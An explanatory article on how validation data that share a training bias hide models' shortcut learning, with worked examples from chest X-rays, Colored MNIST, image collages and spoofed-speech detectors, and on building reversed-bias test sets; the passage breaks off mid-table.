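# How validation data that share the training bias hide a model's shortcuts, and how reversed-bias tests expose them

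## What a shortcut is and how a high validation score can conceal one

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that a model learns from its training examples and that works only when new examples resemble the old ones in some way unrelated to the task. A model meant to recognise cows may learn to recognise grass, because most photographs of cows show grass, and it will then miss a cow on a beach. Developers normally test a model on examples that they held back from training. If those photographs also show cows on grass, the model scores well and the fault stays hidden. The term "shortcut learning" goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper used it to group problems that researchers had discussed under separate names, such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", which is named after a horse that seemed to understand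 language but was watching its questioners' faces.

### A chest X-ray experiment

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, built an example from PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. The model had to distinguish cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) from a normal chest. Frontal chest X-rays come in two views. In the standard posteroanterior (PA) view, the beam enters through the back, usually with the patient standing. In the anteroposterior (AP) view, it enters through the front, and hospitals use this view mostly for patients too ill to stand.

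The team selected 433 images, 218 with cardiomegaly and 215 normal. For training and validation, they used only AP images of enlarged hearts and only PA images of normal ones. They did not alter any pixels or diagnoses, so all the bias came from the choice of images.

Zhang and colleagues started with a ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. They trained it for 20 passes over 275 X-rays and kept the version that best ranked sick patients above healthy ones on 48 validation images. That version correctly classified 100% of the training images and 97.9% (47 of 48) of the validation images. They then tested it on 110 further images, about half of which showed the two combinations missing from training.

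| Heart | View | Training images | Validation images | Test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged | AP | 143 | 21 | 29 | 100.0% |
| Normal | PA | 132 | 27 | 28 | 96.4% |
| Enlarged | PA | 0 | 0 | 25 | 40.0% |
| Normal | AP | 0 | 0 | 28 | 39.3% |

Accuracy was 98.2% over the top two rows and 39.6% over the bottom two. A model that relied only on the heart should do about equally well in all four rows, while one that used only the view would get nearly everything in the bottom rows wrong. This model's results fall between the two. Because the bottom rows contain only 53 images, the true accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 26% to 53%, so the model may not be worse than random guessing on such images. But chance cannot plausibly explain the drop from 98%.

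The view also changes how large the heart looks, which complicates the table's results. In an AP image the heart lies farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Establish Chest X-Ray Image Recognition Model*, a study of elderly patients, reports that the heart can look 15–20% larger relative to the surrounding space. A normal heart in AP therefore looks larger than the normal hearts in the training set, and an enlarged heart in PA looks smaller than the enlarged ones. Even a model that measured only the heart's shadow could lose some accuracy in the bottom rows, and we can't tell how much from the four percentages. Reliance on the view still seems the more likely cause of most of the drop, because networks can identify the view very easily. Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification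 and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, trained a network to do this, and it was right on 99.0% of its PadChest test images.

Zhang and colleagues say that they constructed the perfect link between diagnosis and view, and they present the experiment as a motivating example, not as main evidence. In ordinary hospital data, the link is much weaker. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, analysed 112,104 images from an American collection and found that the odds of a cardiomegaly label were 1.19 times as high in AP as in PA images, after adjusting for age and sex. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the figure was 3.27.

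Shortcuts can arise without anyone planting them. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, trained models on routinely collected X-rays, CT scans, heart traces, lung sounds and clinical notes, then tested them on data from elsewhere. They scored the models by AUROC, where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. Scores fell by 0.20 on average, and a model for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays fell from 0.99 to 0.64. Differences in patients or labelling habits could also cause such a fall, so the team scrambled the pixels of every image, which destroys all anatomy, and trained a new model on the scrambled images. It still reached 0.80 on scrambled images from the original source. Overall brightness alone evidently carried much information about the diagnosis, although this does not prove that the original model used it.

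### Cue, intended feature and shortcut

The *intended feature* is the one the designers want a model to use, here the size of the heart. A *cue*, or spurious feature, is correlated with the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about, like the view. The *shortcut* is the learnt rule that relies on the cue, roughly "AP means enlarged". It fails on cases where the cue does not match the right answer.

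Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. The formal definition in the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) first marks some input features as relevant to the task, then counts a correlation between any other feature and the answer as spurious. Two features can therefore swap roles when the task changes. Mitsuyama and colleagues' network was trained to identify the view, so the view was the intended feature and heart size became the misleading cue in some of its errors, where it classified PA images with large hearts as AP.

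In *aligned examples* the cue points to the right answer, and in *conflicting examples* it points to a wrong one. The top two rows of the table are aligned and the bottom two are conflicting. The table divides the data by answer and cue into four groups, and *worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. For the X-ray model, that is 39.3%, on normal hearts in AP view.

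Worst-group accuracy is useful because a model's average accuracy can be high even when it does badly on one group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured both on three tasks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, the background is the cue. Average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the answer and gender as the cue, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. In the third task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" were a cue for contradiction, and accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

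### What the different datasets are for

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model's parameters to the *training set*. They use the *validation set* to compare versions of the model and to adjust settings that training does not fit, such as when to stop. They keep the *test set* for a final measurement. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act makes much the same distinctions and describes testing data as the means of an "independent evaluation" before a system goes on the market. However, independent test data can still be the same kind of data as the training set. Developers commonly split one collection at random, so all three parts have any bias that the collection has.

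*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as adapting a pre-trained model to a particular task or domain. The earlier stage, pre-training, uses most of the data and computing power. For today's large general-purpose models, it involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The X-ray model went through the same two stages on a much smaller scale. It learned general visual skills from everyday photographs, then learned to apply them to its task from 275 X-rays.

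How a held-out set mixes aligned and conflicting examples largely determines what its score can show. A *matched validation set*, also called in-distribution validation, has the same bias as the training data. In a *balanced test set* the cue carries no information about the right answer. A *reversed-bias test set* (other names are "reversely biased" and "anti-biased") contains mostly conflicting examples, which its makers obtain by selecting or constructing them. Suppose that 95% of the training images had been aligned, instead of all of them. The three sets could then look like this:

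| Answer and cue | Matched | Balanced | Reversed-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, AP (aligned) | 47.5% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Normal heart, PA (aligned) | 47.5% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Enlarged heart, PA (conflicting) | 2.5% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Normal heart, AP (conflicting) | 2.5% | 25% | 47.5% |
| *Score of a model with the four accuracies above* | *95.3%* | *68.9%* | *42.6%* |

Each score in the last row is the sum of the groups' accuracies, each multiplied by that group's share of the set. The model is the same in every column, and only the mixture changes. Subtracting the reversed-bias score from the matched score gives the *matched-reversed gap*, here 52.7 points. The gap is larger in the real experiment because the matched data contained no conflicting images. With the 57 aligned test images as the matched set and the 53 conflicting ones as the reversed set, it is 58.6 points. On the full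 set of 110 test images, which is close to balanced, the model got 77 right, or 70%.

A validation set can be balanced without having equal numbers in every group. The Waterbirds validation set is an example, according to the counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023). In the strongly biased training set, landbirds make up 98.4% of the birds on land backgrounds and 14.8% of those on water. In the validation set, they make up about 78% on either background, so the background no longer helps predict which kind of bird is in the picture.

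### Why this is not overfitting

A model *overfits* when it learns peculiarities of the individual training examples, in the extreme case by memorising them. It then does well on the training set and badly on new examples of the same sort. A matched validation set is a good way to detect this, and under the AI Act's definition, validation data should help prevent faults such as underfitting and overfitting. The X-ray model's headline scores show little sign of overfitting, since it lost only 2.1 points between training and validation. What it had learnt carried over well to new patients, provided their X-rays kept the same link between diagnosis and view.

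Geirhos and colleagues distinguish overfitting from shortcut learning by the data on which a rule works. An overfitting rule works only on the training data. A shortcut also works on new data from the same source but fails on data that differ systematically, while the intended rule works on all three. In their example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape, because it had learnt to use location instead of shape.

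A model can both rely on a shortcut and overfit, and the two faults are then hard to tell apart. The Waterbirds training set of 4,795 images includes only 56 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues found that their standard model classified every training image correctly, including these 56, but reached only 60.0% accuracy on its worst group of test images. It had fit the few exceptions without learning a rule that held for new ones, which is overfitting within a rare group by any ordinary definition. This failure would barely lower the score on a validation set matched to the training data, because images whose background conflicts with the bird make up just 5% of the training data and would make up about the same share of the validation set.

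### Two meanings of "bias"

In public debate, a biased AI system is usually an unfair one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines bias as "systematic errors in algorithmic systems that favour certain groups or worldviews". In the older statistical sense, which the literature review *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) also records, bias is a systematic distortion of a result by an unaccounted-for factor, and it doesn't imply prejudice. "Biased data" here means data in which a cue correlates with the answer. The X-ray images were biased in this sense, and so is a set of cow photographs all taken in meadows.

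A shortcut can also be unfair when its cue is a fact about people, such as gender. In the celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, blond men account for 1,387 of 162,770 training images. A model that relies on gender to predict hair colour will tend to misclassify these men, and so treats one group of people worse than others. The technical difference between shortcuts and unfairness is small, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, and many methods for reducing one can also be used to reduce the other. But a model without shortcuts can still be unfair, for instance if it accurately reproduces prejudiced decisions recorded in its training labels.

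## Why a matched validation set cannot tell a shortcut from the intended rule

The chest X-ray model's validation score was a fair estimate of its accuracy only on X-rays with the same link between view and diagnosis as the training data.

The same thing happens whenever three conditions hold:

1. The validation data have the same joint distribution of cue and answer as the training data. If 95% of the training examples are aligned, so are about 95% of the validation examples.
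2. The validation score is an average over all of those examples.
3. The cue predicts the answer at least as well as whatever the model would otherwise have used.

When the validation set shares the training bias, a model that relies on the shortcut cue will score as well as one that doesn't, or better, apart from sampling variation.

A random split usually gives the training and validation sets the same bias. According to Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, this is why high scores survive both model selection and standard testing. In robotics, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, define an evaluation as in-distribution if the cue still accompanies the intended feature as it did in training, for example if the object that a robot must pick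 up still lies on the same background texture.

Averaging then hides the poor results on the few conflicting examples. Kooi (2022) points out in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* that every reported metric is an average over many subgroups, including some that nobody has thought to record.

The condition on the strength of the cue is the easiest to dispute. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) focuses on tasks where the intended feature fully determines the answer but the cue is right only most of the time. If the cue is right 95% of the time, a model that relies only on the cue scores 95% on a matched validation set and one that uses the intended feature perfectly scores 100%, so developers could use the set to pick the better model. But they can only compare the models that training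 has produced, and networks tend to learn whichever feature is easier. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) reports an experiment on coloured digits in which shape predicted the answer better than colour did, yet the network learned 26 colour features and only 4 shape features.

Delzer and Bender found the same problem with the Squares dataset. Each image shows a small red square on a background, and the task is to classify the square as dark or bright. The square's brightness always determines the answer, while the background's brightness agreed with it in 98% of the 800 training images and the 200 validation images. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch could in principle have scored 100%, but it learned to judge the background and scored 97.5% on the validation images. On a balanced test set it scored 51.1%, about chance. Someone who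 saw only the validation score would have had little reason to suspect that a better rule existed.

Delzer and Bender found much the same when training a network to detect breast cancer metastases in microscope images of tissue. The images came from two hospitals and differed in colour cast, which was the shortcut cue. The network scored 99.0% on matched validation images and 55.3% on a balanced test set.

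### The arithmetic of a mixed score

Let *q* be the share of aligned examples in a dataset. Let *A* be a model's accuracy on aligned examples and *C* its accuracy on conflicting ones. Weighting each accuracy by its share of the examples, as in the X-ray table, gives

accuracy(*q*) = *q*·*A* + (1 − *q*)·*C*.

A reversed-bias test set that mirrors the matched one has 1 − *q* in place of *q*, so the model scores (1 − *q*)·*A* + *q*·*C* on it. The matched-reversed gap is therefore

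gap = (2*q* − 1)(*A* − *C*).

This assumes that the two sets differ only in their mix of aligned and conflicting examples, so each kind is equally hard in both.

Here are two imaginary models, with *q* = 0.95 in the matched set:

| | Aligned (*A*) | Conflicting (*C*) | Matched | Balanced | Reversed-bias | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| Model 2 | 99% | 30% | 95.6% | 64.5% | 33.5% | 62.1 points |

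Model 2 scores more than five points higher than Model 1 on the matched set, and a developer who had only that set would pick it. The set has 19 aligned examples for every conflicting one, so a one-point gain on aligned examples offsets a 19-point loss on conflicting ones. Model 2 could get every conflicting example wrong and still score 94.1%, well ahead of Model 1.

Collecting more validation data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 95.6%, which was already roughly correct, more precise. It would still give one score, which cannot determine both *A* and *C*. With *q* = 0.95, a matched score of exactly 95% is compatible with any value of *C* from 0% to 100%, because *A* only has to fall from 100% to 94.7% as *C* rises.

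A second score from a different mixture determines both unknowns, *A* and *C*. For the Squares network, the scores of 97.5% (with *q* = 0.98) and 51.1% (with *q* = 0.5) imply that *A* is about 99% and *C* about 3%. On a test set with the bias reversed (*q* = 0.02), the same network would score only about 5%.

On many benchmarks, models that do better on data like their training data also do better on data from elsewhere, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". If this held in general, the validation score would at least rank models correctly, even when it overstated the accuracy of all of them. But by the formula, Model 2 beats Model 1 on any dataset with more than about 87% aligned examples, so a test on data from a new source would confirm the wrong order if 90% of the examples happened to be aligned.

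*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks change the data without changing the spurious correlation in a way that hurts models relying on it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy on the line can arise from averaging over very different test examples, and they developed a method for finding the subsets whose failures the average hides. Accuracy on the line is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of shortcuts, unless somebody has checked how the cue behaves in the new data.

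### Colored MNIST

The best-known demonstration is a task that Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They constructed it so that the cue would be a better predictor than the intended feature, in three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
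2. Flip that label with a probability of 25% to get the final label. No rule that looks only at the digit can then be right more than 75% of the time.
3. Colour the digit red or green to match the final label, but with a certain share of exceptions. In one training set, or "environment", the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time. In the other it agrees 90% of the time, and in the test environment only 10% of the time.

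A model that uses only colour gets every aligned image right and every conflicting one wrong, so its accuracy equals *q*, which is 80%, 90% and 10% in the three environments. A model that uses only the digit is 75% accurate in all three.

The most accurate rule for data with this bias uses colour alone, and it averages 85% over the two training environments. Using the digit as well would not improve accuracy, because colour is more often right when the two features point to different answers. The colour shortcut therefore also scores higher than the intended rule on a validation set with the same bias.

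Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks in several ways and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

The figures in the middle column are accuracies on the training images. Ordinary training probably got above 85% because the network memorised some of the exceptions. On held-out images with the same bias, the network could not be expected to beat 85%, but it would still score about ten points higher than any model that ignored colour. In the test environment, it did far worse than random guessing.

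The paper proposed invariant risk minimization, a method for finding features for which the same final classifier is the best choice in every training environment. Colour fails this requirement because its reliability changes from 80% to 90% between environments, while the digit's stays at 75%. The method works only if the developer keeps the two environments separate, since pooling them produces a single dataset in which colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time.

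The method was less successful than the task. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried it on another coloured version of MNIST, using the original code, and found it no better than ordinary training, although training on greyscale images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) documented further failures, most clearly in a version where the digit was the spurious cue and colour was the stable feature. By 2022 there were many rival methods, and *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reported their results under DomainBed, a common testing protocol. In the reversed environment, neither ordinary training nor any rival method in DomainBed's official results got above 10.5%, and a model that read only the colour would have got 10%. The paper's own method did about 50 points better, which the paper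 attributes largely to weakening the spurious correlation in both the training and the validation data.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes the usual pattern, in which accuracy is high in the environments where colour is right 90% and 80% of the time and poor in the reversed one. Adding a training environment where colour was right 70% of the time did not help, but adding one where it was mostly wrong brought accuracy in the worst environment much closer to the median.

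Colored MNIST is an artificial task, and its designers chose the numbers so that the shortcut would score higher than the intended rule on matched data. Hospital data have given similar results, though again with planted cues. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that models trained in the ordinary way depended entirely on the cue when the correlation was extreme, and did worse than chance once the correlation flipped. One comparison model that scored exceptionally well in an environment where the cue still worked also depended on it completely. The damage was smaller with weaker correlations, as the formula would suggest, since a weaker cue raises a model's score less on matched data.

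### When the cue is never wrong

If every training example is aligned, *q* is 1 and the formula reduces to accuracy = *A*. Accuracy on conflicting examples no longer affects the result, so matched data cannot measure it, however much there is. This was true for the X-ray model, and it is true for a model in one of Kooi's examples, where one manufacturer's machines scanned all the sick patients and another's scanned all the healthy ones. The model can classify such data perfectly by recognising the machine, but if it does, it will be right only half the time when each machine has scanned equal numbers of sick and healthy patients.

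Researchers study this case with collages, images made by joining pictures from different datasets. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. In the training images, both halves indicated the same one of ten answers, so a network could learn to read the digit, recognise the photograph, or do some of each. The team checked which it had learned with two test sets, in each of which one half still matched the answer and the other was random.

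A standard network relied on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance (10%) on the test set where only the photograph was informative. Teney and colleagues then changed only the activation function, the simple function that each unit of the network applies to its input. They searched for one version that favoured the digit and another that favoured the photograph, and both worked to some degree. The network with the photograph-favouring version still did worse on photographs than one trained on data where only the photograph was informative, and after enough training it drifted back towards the digit, the simpler feature.

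The training data were equally ambiguous in every case, so the difference between the networks came from their design. To steer the networks, the team had to use validation sets in which only one half was informative, because a matched validation set would have contained the same ambiguity as the training set.

The network in this experiment was tiny, with a single layer of 32 units, but larger ones behave in the same way. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested four full-sized image-recognition networks on a two-class version, where a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck. When the digits were random, the AUROC of one of them, ResNet-50, fell from 1.0 to 0.5, the level of guessing, and the other three also relied exclusively on the digit. Training many copies in the hope that some will learn a different rule doesn't help much either. *Evading the Simplicity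 Bias* (2021) trained five sets of 32 ordinary models on collages with four informative tiles, and all of them used only the MNIST digit and stayed at chance on the other three tiles. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), which also uses such collages, points out that there are at least four equally valid ways to understand the task. Nothing in the data makes the digit a cue and the truck the intended feature, because that distinction comes only from people wanting a truck detector.

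A matched validation score may mislead someone who wants a model that follows the intended rule. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a series of networks on the two-class collages of digits and photographs. After each round, Yunis identified the directions in the network's weights that mattered most and prevented the next network from using them, which gradually forced the networks away from the digits. To test what each network relied on, Yunis swapped the digits but kept the photographs and correct answers the same, so that the digit in every image pointed to the wrong answer. The early networks then got almost everything wrong. Swapping the photographs instead made no difference to the early networks, but it caused errors on more than 70% of images in later rounds. The error on ordinary validation images also rose over these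 rounds, because trucks are harder to recognise than digits, so someone choosing by validation score would have kept the first network, which had learned nothing about trucks.

### Looking at the conflicting examples directly

Most real cues are imperfect, so a matched validation set usually contains some examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. If the cue is known and there are enough of these examples, the model's performance on them shows whether it relies on the cue. Splitting the validation set by answer and cue would have exposed Model 2 without a special test set.

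How many examples are plentiful? If a model gets a share *C* of *n* conflicting examples right, the standard error of that share is √(*C*(1 − *C*)/*n*), and the true accuracy plausibly lies within about two standard errors either way. For a model that gets 30% of them right:

| Conflicting examples | Matched validation set needed at *q* = 0.95 | Standard error | Plausible range for *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
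| 100 | 2,000 | 4.6 points | 21% to 39% |
| 20 | 400 | 10.2 points | 10% to 50% |

This formula is a little rough with only 20 examples, and an exact calculation gives 12% to 54%. The overall score is much more certain, since Model 2's 95.6% would have a margin of only about two points on 400 validation examples. That apparent precision can distract from how little we know about the conflicting cases.

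Even 20 conflicting examples are enough to reveal a problem. A model that gets 99% of aligned examples right but only 6 of 20 conflicting ones clearly has one, even allowing for sampling error. But 20 examples are too few to show whether an attempted repair has worked. If the repaired model gets 50% of them right, the 20-point improvement has a margin of error of about 30 points. With 100 examples, the margin would be about 13 points, and the same improvement would be fairly clear.

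Many datasets fall short of even 20. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept theirs small, to imitate medical projects, which left four conflicting images in each validation set with 98% alignment in both classes. On Squares, the reported scores imply that the network got all four wrong, which correctly indicated a problem but was based on only four images. On the tissue images, the scores imply that it got two of the four right, or 50%, compared with around 11% on the balanced test set. Delzer and Bender conclude that such small groups make validation results unreliable for choosing models or settings, even when every group is labelled.

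The training set has more conflicting examples, but they can be misleading because a model may memorise them. The Squares network classified all 16 of its conflicting training images correctly, evidently from memory. The otherwise sensible procedure in *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, may be vulnerable to this problem. For each candidate cue, it takes the training examples where the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. It then tests whether the classifier gives the label the cue suggests more often on those examples than on examples without the cue. A classifier that had memorised its exceptions would pass this test even if it relied on the cue elsewhere.

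A shortcut is harder to find when nobody has thought of the cue, because there are no labels to split the data by. Kooi notes that finding one may take specialist knowledge that developers lack. But a model's errors can reveal the cue. On 1,000 matched validation examples, Model 2 would make about 45 errors, about 35 of them on conflicting examples. Kooi recommends having a clinician look for patterns in the errors, and most of Model 2's errors would share one. The clinician would be more likely to notice a colour cast or a hospital's tag than a slight difference in overall brightness.

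Software can do part of this search. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) starts from the idea that a fully trained model handles aligned examples with one shared rule but has fitted each exception separately, which makes its answers on the exceptions fragile. Kumar applied a fixed disturbance to the training inputs and selected those whose predictions flipped. Using these examples to rebalance the training of a Waterbirds model raised its worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The procedure needs no group labels at any stage. Delzer and Bender had more trouble with an older technique, which groups images by the regions that influenced the model's decision. It worked poorly with complex cues and very small groups. Where it worked, it often took so much tuning that they doubted whether someone who didn't already know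 the cue could have repeated the result.

All of these checks need at least a few conflicting examples. If the cue is never wrong in the collection, someone has to find such examples elsewhere or make them.

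## How reversed-bias test sets are built and read

Conflicting examples are rare in ordinary held-out data, so testers have to build a set of them. They can select them from a larger collection, create them by changing the cue in existing examples, or deliberately train a biased model and collect the examples it gets wrong.

### Picking examples from a larger collection

Resampling only changes which examples go into the test:

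1. Record the correct answer and the state of the cue for every held-out example.
2. Count the examples in each of the four groups.
3. Choose a mixture, say 95% conflicting, and keep the two answers as frequent as they are in the matched set.
4. Draw at random from each group until the scarcest one runs out.

The resulting set contains only real, unaltered examples, but usually few of them. If 95% of 1,000 held-out X-rays are aligned, only 50 are conflicting, so a set that is 95% conflicting can have only about 53 images.

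The conflicting cases may also be unusual in other ways. Someone with a normal heart and an AP image, for instance, was probably too ill to stand for some other reason. A model could do badly on such patients for reasons unrelated to the view. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of pacemakers that usually appear with text markers on the X-ray. A drop in the score on resampled data can't show whether the model was using the pacemakers or the text markers.

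### Planting a cue in speech recordings and flipping it

When conflicting examples are scarce, a tester can make one from any aligned example by editing it. The tester changes the cue so that it points to the wrong answer, keeps the correct answer and everything else the same, and then checks that the edit changed only the cue. This is easiest when the cue is simple, such as background noise.

Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues, in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, which they presented at the Interspeech conference in 2023, did this with detectors of fake speech. Such a detector has to distinguish recordings of real people from "spoofed" ones, made by speech synthesis or voice conversion. The team used ASVspoof 2019, a public benchmark with six kinds of attack in the training data and thirteen in the test data. They planted one of five cues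 at a time:

- MP3 compression at a random quality
- white noise at a random level
- loudness reset to a random level
- digital zeros in place of some of the non-speech parts
- μ-law encoding, which rounds the signal coarsely

They edited every file of one class and no file of the other, so the planted cue was always right in training. At test time it was either always right again or always wrong:

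| Configuration | Edited in training | Edited in testing | Planted cue at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| A | Genuine speech | Genuine speech | Same as in training |
| B | Spoofed speech | Spoofed speech | Same as in training |
| C | Genuine speech | Spoofed speech | Flipped |
| D | Spoofed speech | Genuine speech | Flipped |

The study reports equal error rates. A detector scores each recording and accepts it as genuine if the score is above a threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine recordings rejected equals the share of spoofed recordings accepted. Perfect detection gives 0% and guessing gives 50%. A rate near 100% means the detector scores almost every spoofed recording above almost every genuine one.

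The oldest and simplest of the three detectors, a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), had an error rate of 7.92% on the unedited data. With planted cues, its results were:

| Planted cue | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.00% | 0.00% | 99.99% | 97.85% |
| White noise | 0.00% | 0.01% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| Loudness | 7.61% | 7.83% | 8.44% | 9.00% |
| Zeroed non-speech | 2.40% | 0.57% | 81.67% | 90.53% |
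| μ-law encoding | 0.41% | 0.38% | 78.79% | 82.02% |

The noise-trained detector would have looked perfect if validated on configuration A or B, but it was wrong about nearly everything when the cue was flipped. The loudness row is an exception. That cue was just as reliable in training, but the GMM made almost no use of it, which shows that a model doesn't necessarily learn every correlation in its training data.

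Shim and colleagues also fitted a linear model to the detectors' standardised scores, to separate the effects of the speech and the planted cue. If *d* is the effect of the recording being genuine and *β* the effect of the cue, the average score for genuine speech minus the average for fakes is *d* + 2*β* when the cue stays the same and *d* − 2*β* when it flips. For the GMM with white noise, *d* was 0.120 and *β* was 0.533, which gives gaps of +1.19 and −0.95, so fakes scored higher on average after the flip. The fit is rough. For μ-law encoding, it implies a gap of +0.20 after the flip, which would mean genuine speech still scored higher on average, yet the measured error was around 80%.

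The other two detectors, LCNN and AASIST, were neural networks. The published table lists the same error rates for both in all 21 rows, but their regression results differ, so at least one column is probably a copying error. An extended version of the study, *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026), gives separate figures for an AASIST trained with extra audio distortions. Flipped noise still pushed its error above 99.8% in both configurations. Flipped MP3 compression raised it to 36%, and μ-law encoding made almost no difference, with errors of about 2%.

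### Generated edits to medical images

No simple filter will remove a pacemaker from an X-ray. Weng and colleagues used a diffusion model, a generator that has learnt to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. Their 2023 method, FastDiME, works as follows:

1. Train the diffusion model, and train a separate classifier to recognise the cue.
2. Add noise to a test image, but not enough to erase it.
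3. Remove the noise step by step. At each step, nudge the image towards the opposite state of the cue, with a penalty for straying from the original.
4. In the later steps, put the original pixels back wherever the image has hardly changed.

An older method, DiME, needed over 12 hours to edit 1,000 photographs of faces, and FastDiME took about 46 minutes.

To check whether the edits revealed shortcuts, the team trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart from data with different degrees of bias. They then measured AUROC on a matched set, on a balanced set, and on the same balanced set with the pacemaker added or removed in every image:

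| Enlarged-heart training images with a pacemaker | Matched | Balanced | Balanced, cue flipped | Mean absolute change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.12 |

If the cue does not predict the answer, flipping it in every image will not make it predictive. The flipped set is therefore not a reversed-bias set, and there is no reason for the fourth column to be lower than the third. (Flipping the cue throughout the *matched* set would reverse the bias.) The evidence is in the last column, which compares each image with its edited version.

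The changes in that column also need a baseline. Training gave the network in the bottom row no reason to rely on pacemakers, yet its confidence still moved by 0.12 on average, so the 0.15 in the row above is weak evidence of a shortcut. The direction of the change is more informative, because random changes caused by the edit mostly cancel out when the average keeps their sign. Removing a pacemaker lowered the 75% network's confidence in an enlarged heart by 0.14 on average but raised the 50% network's by 0.01.

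A generator can also learn the bias it is supposed to help detect. If most patients with pacemakers in its training data also have enlarged hearts, it may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the cue classifier only on diseased patients and by restricting how much of the image could change. They report that some edits still altered more than the cue.

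Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, applied a newer generator to the AP and PA views, with the task of detecting effusion (fluid around the lungs). They resampled a public collection to get ten training sets in which the view predicted effusion more and more strongly. Effusion appeared in 9.9% of AP images and 17.9% of PA images in the least biased set, and in 0.6% and 81.0% in the most biased. In these sets, effusion is more common in PA images, which is the opposite of the usual link between AP images and illness.

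The generator produced a version of each test image showing the same patient in the other view. The *change rate* is the share of images for which the classifier's yes-or-no answer then changed. It rose from 11% for the least biased classifiers to 47% for the most biased, while AUROC on the real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. When the images were instead mirrored, slightly shifted or recoloured, the change rate stayed flat across the ten bias levels.

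A second experiment in the paper, with three levels of bias, shows the measures side by side:

| Bias level | AUROC, real images | AUROC, view flipped | Change rate | AUROC difference between AP and PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.841 | 0.748 | 7.0% | 0.081 |
| 0.75 | 0.816 | 0.663 | 25.3% | 0.062 |
| 0.95 | 0.703 | 0.531 | 59.3% | 0.084 |

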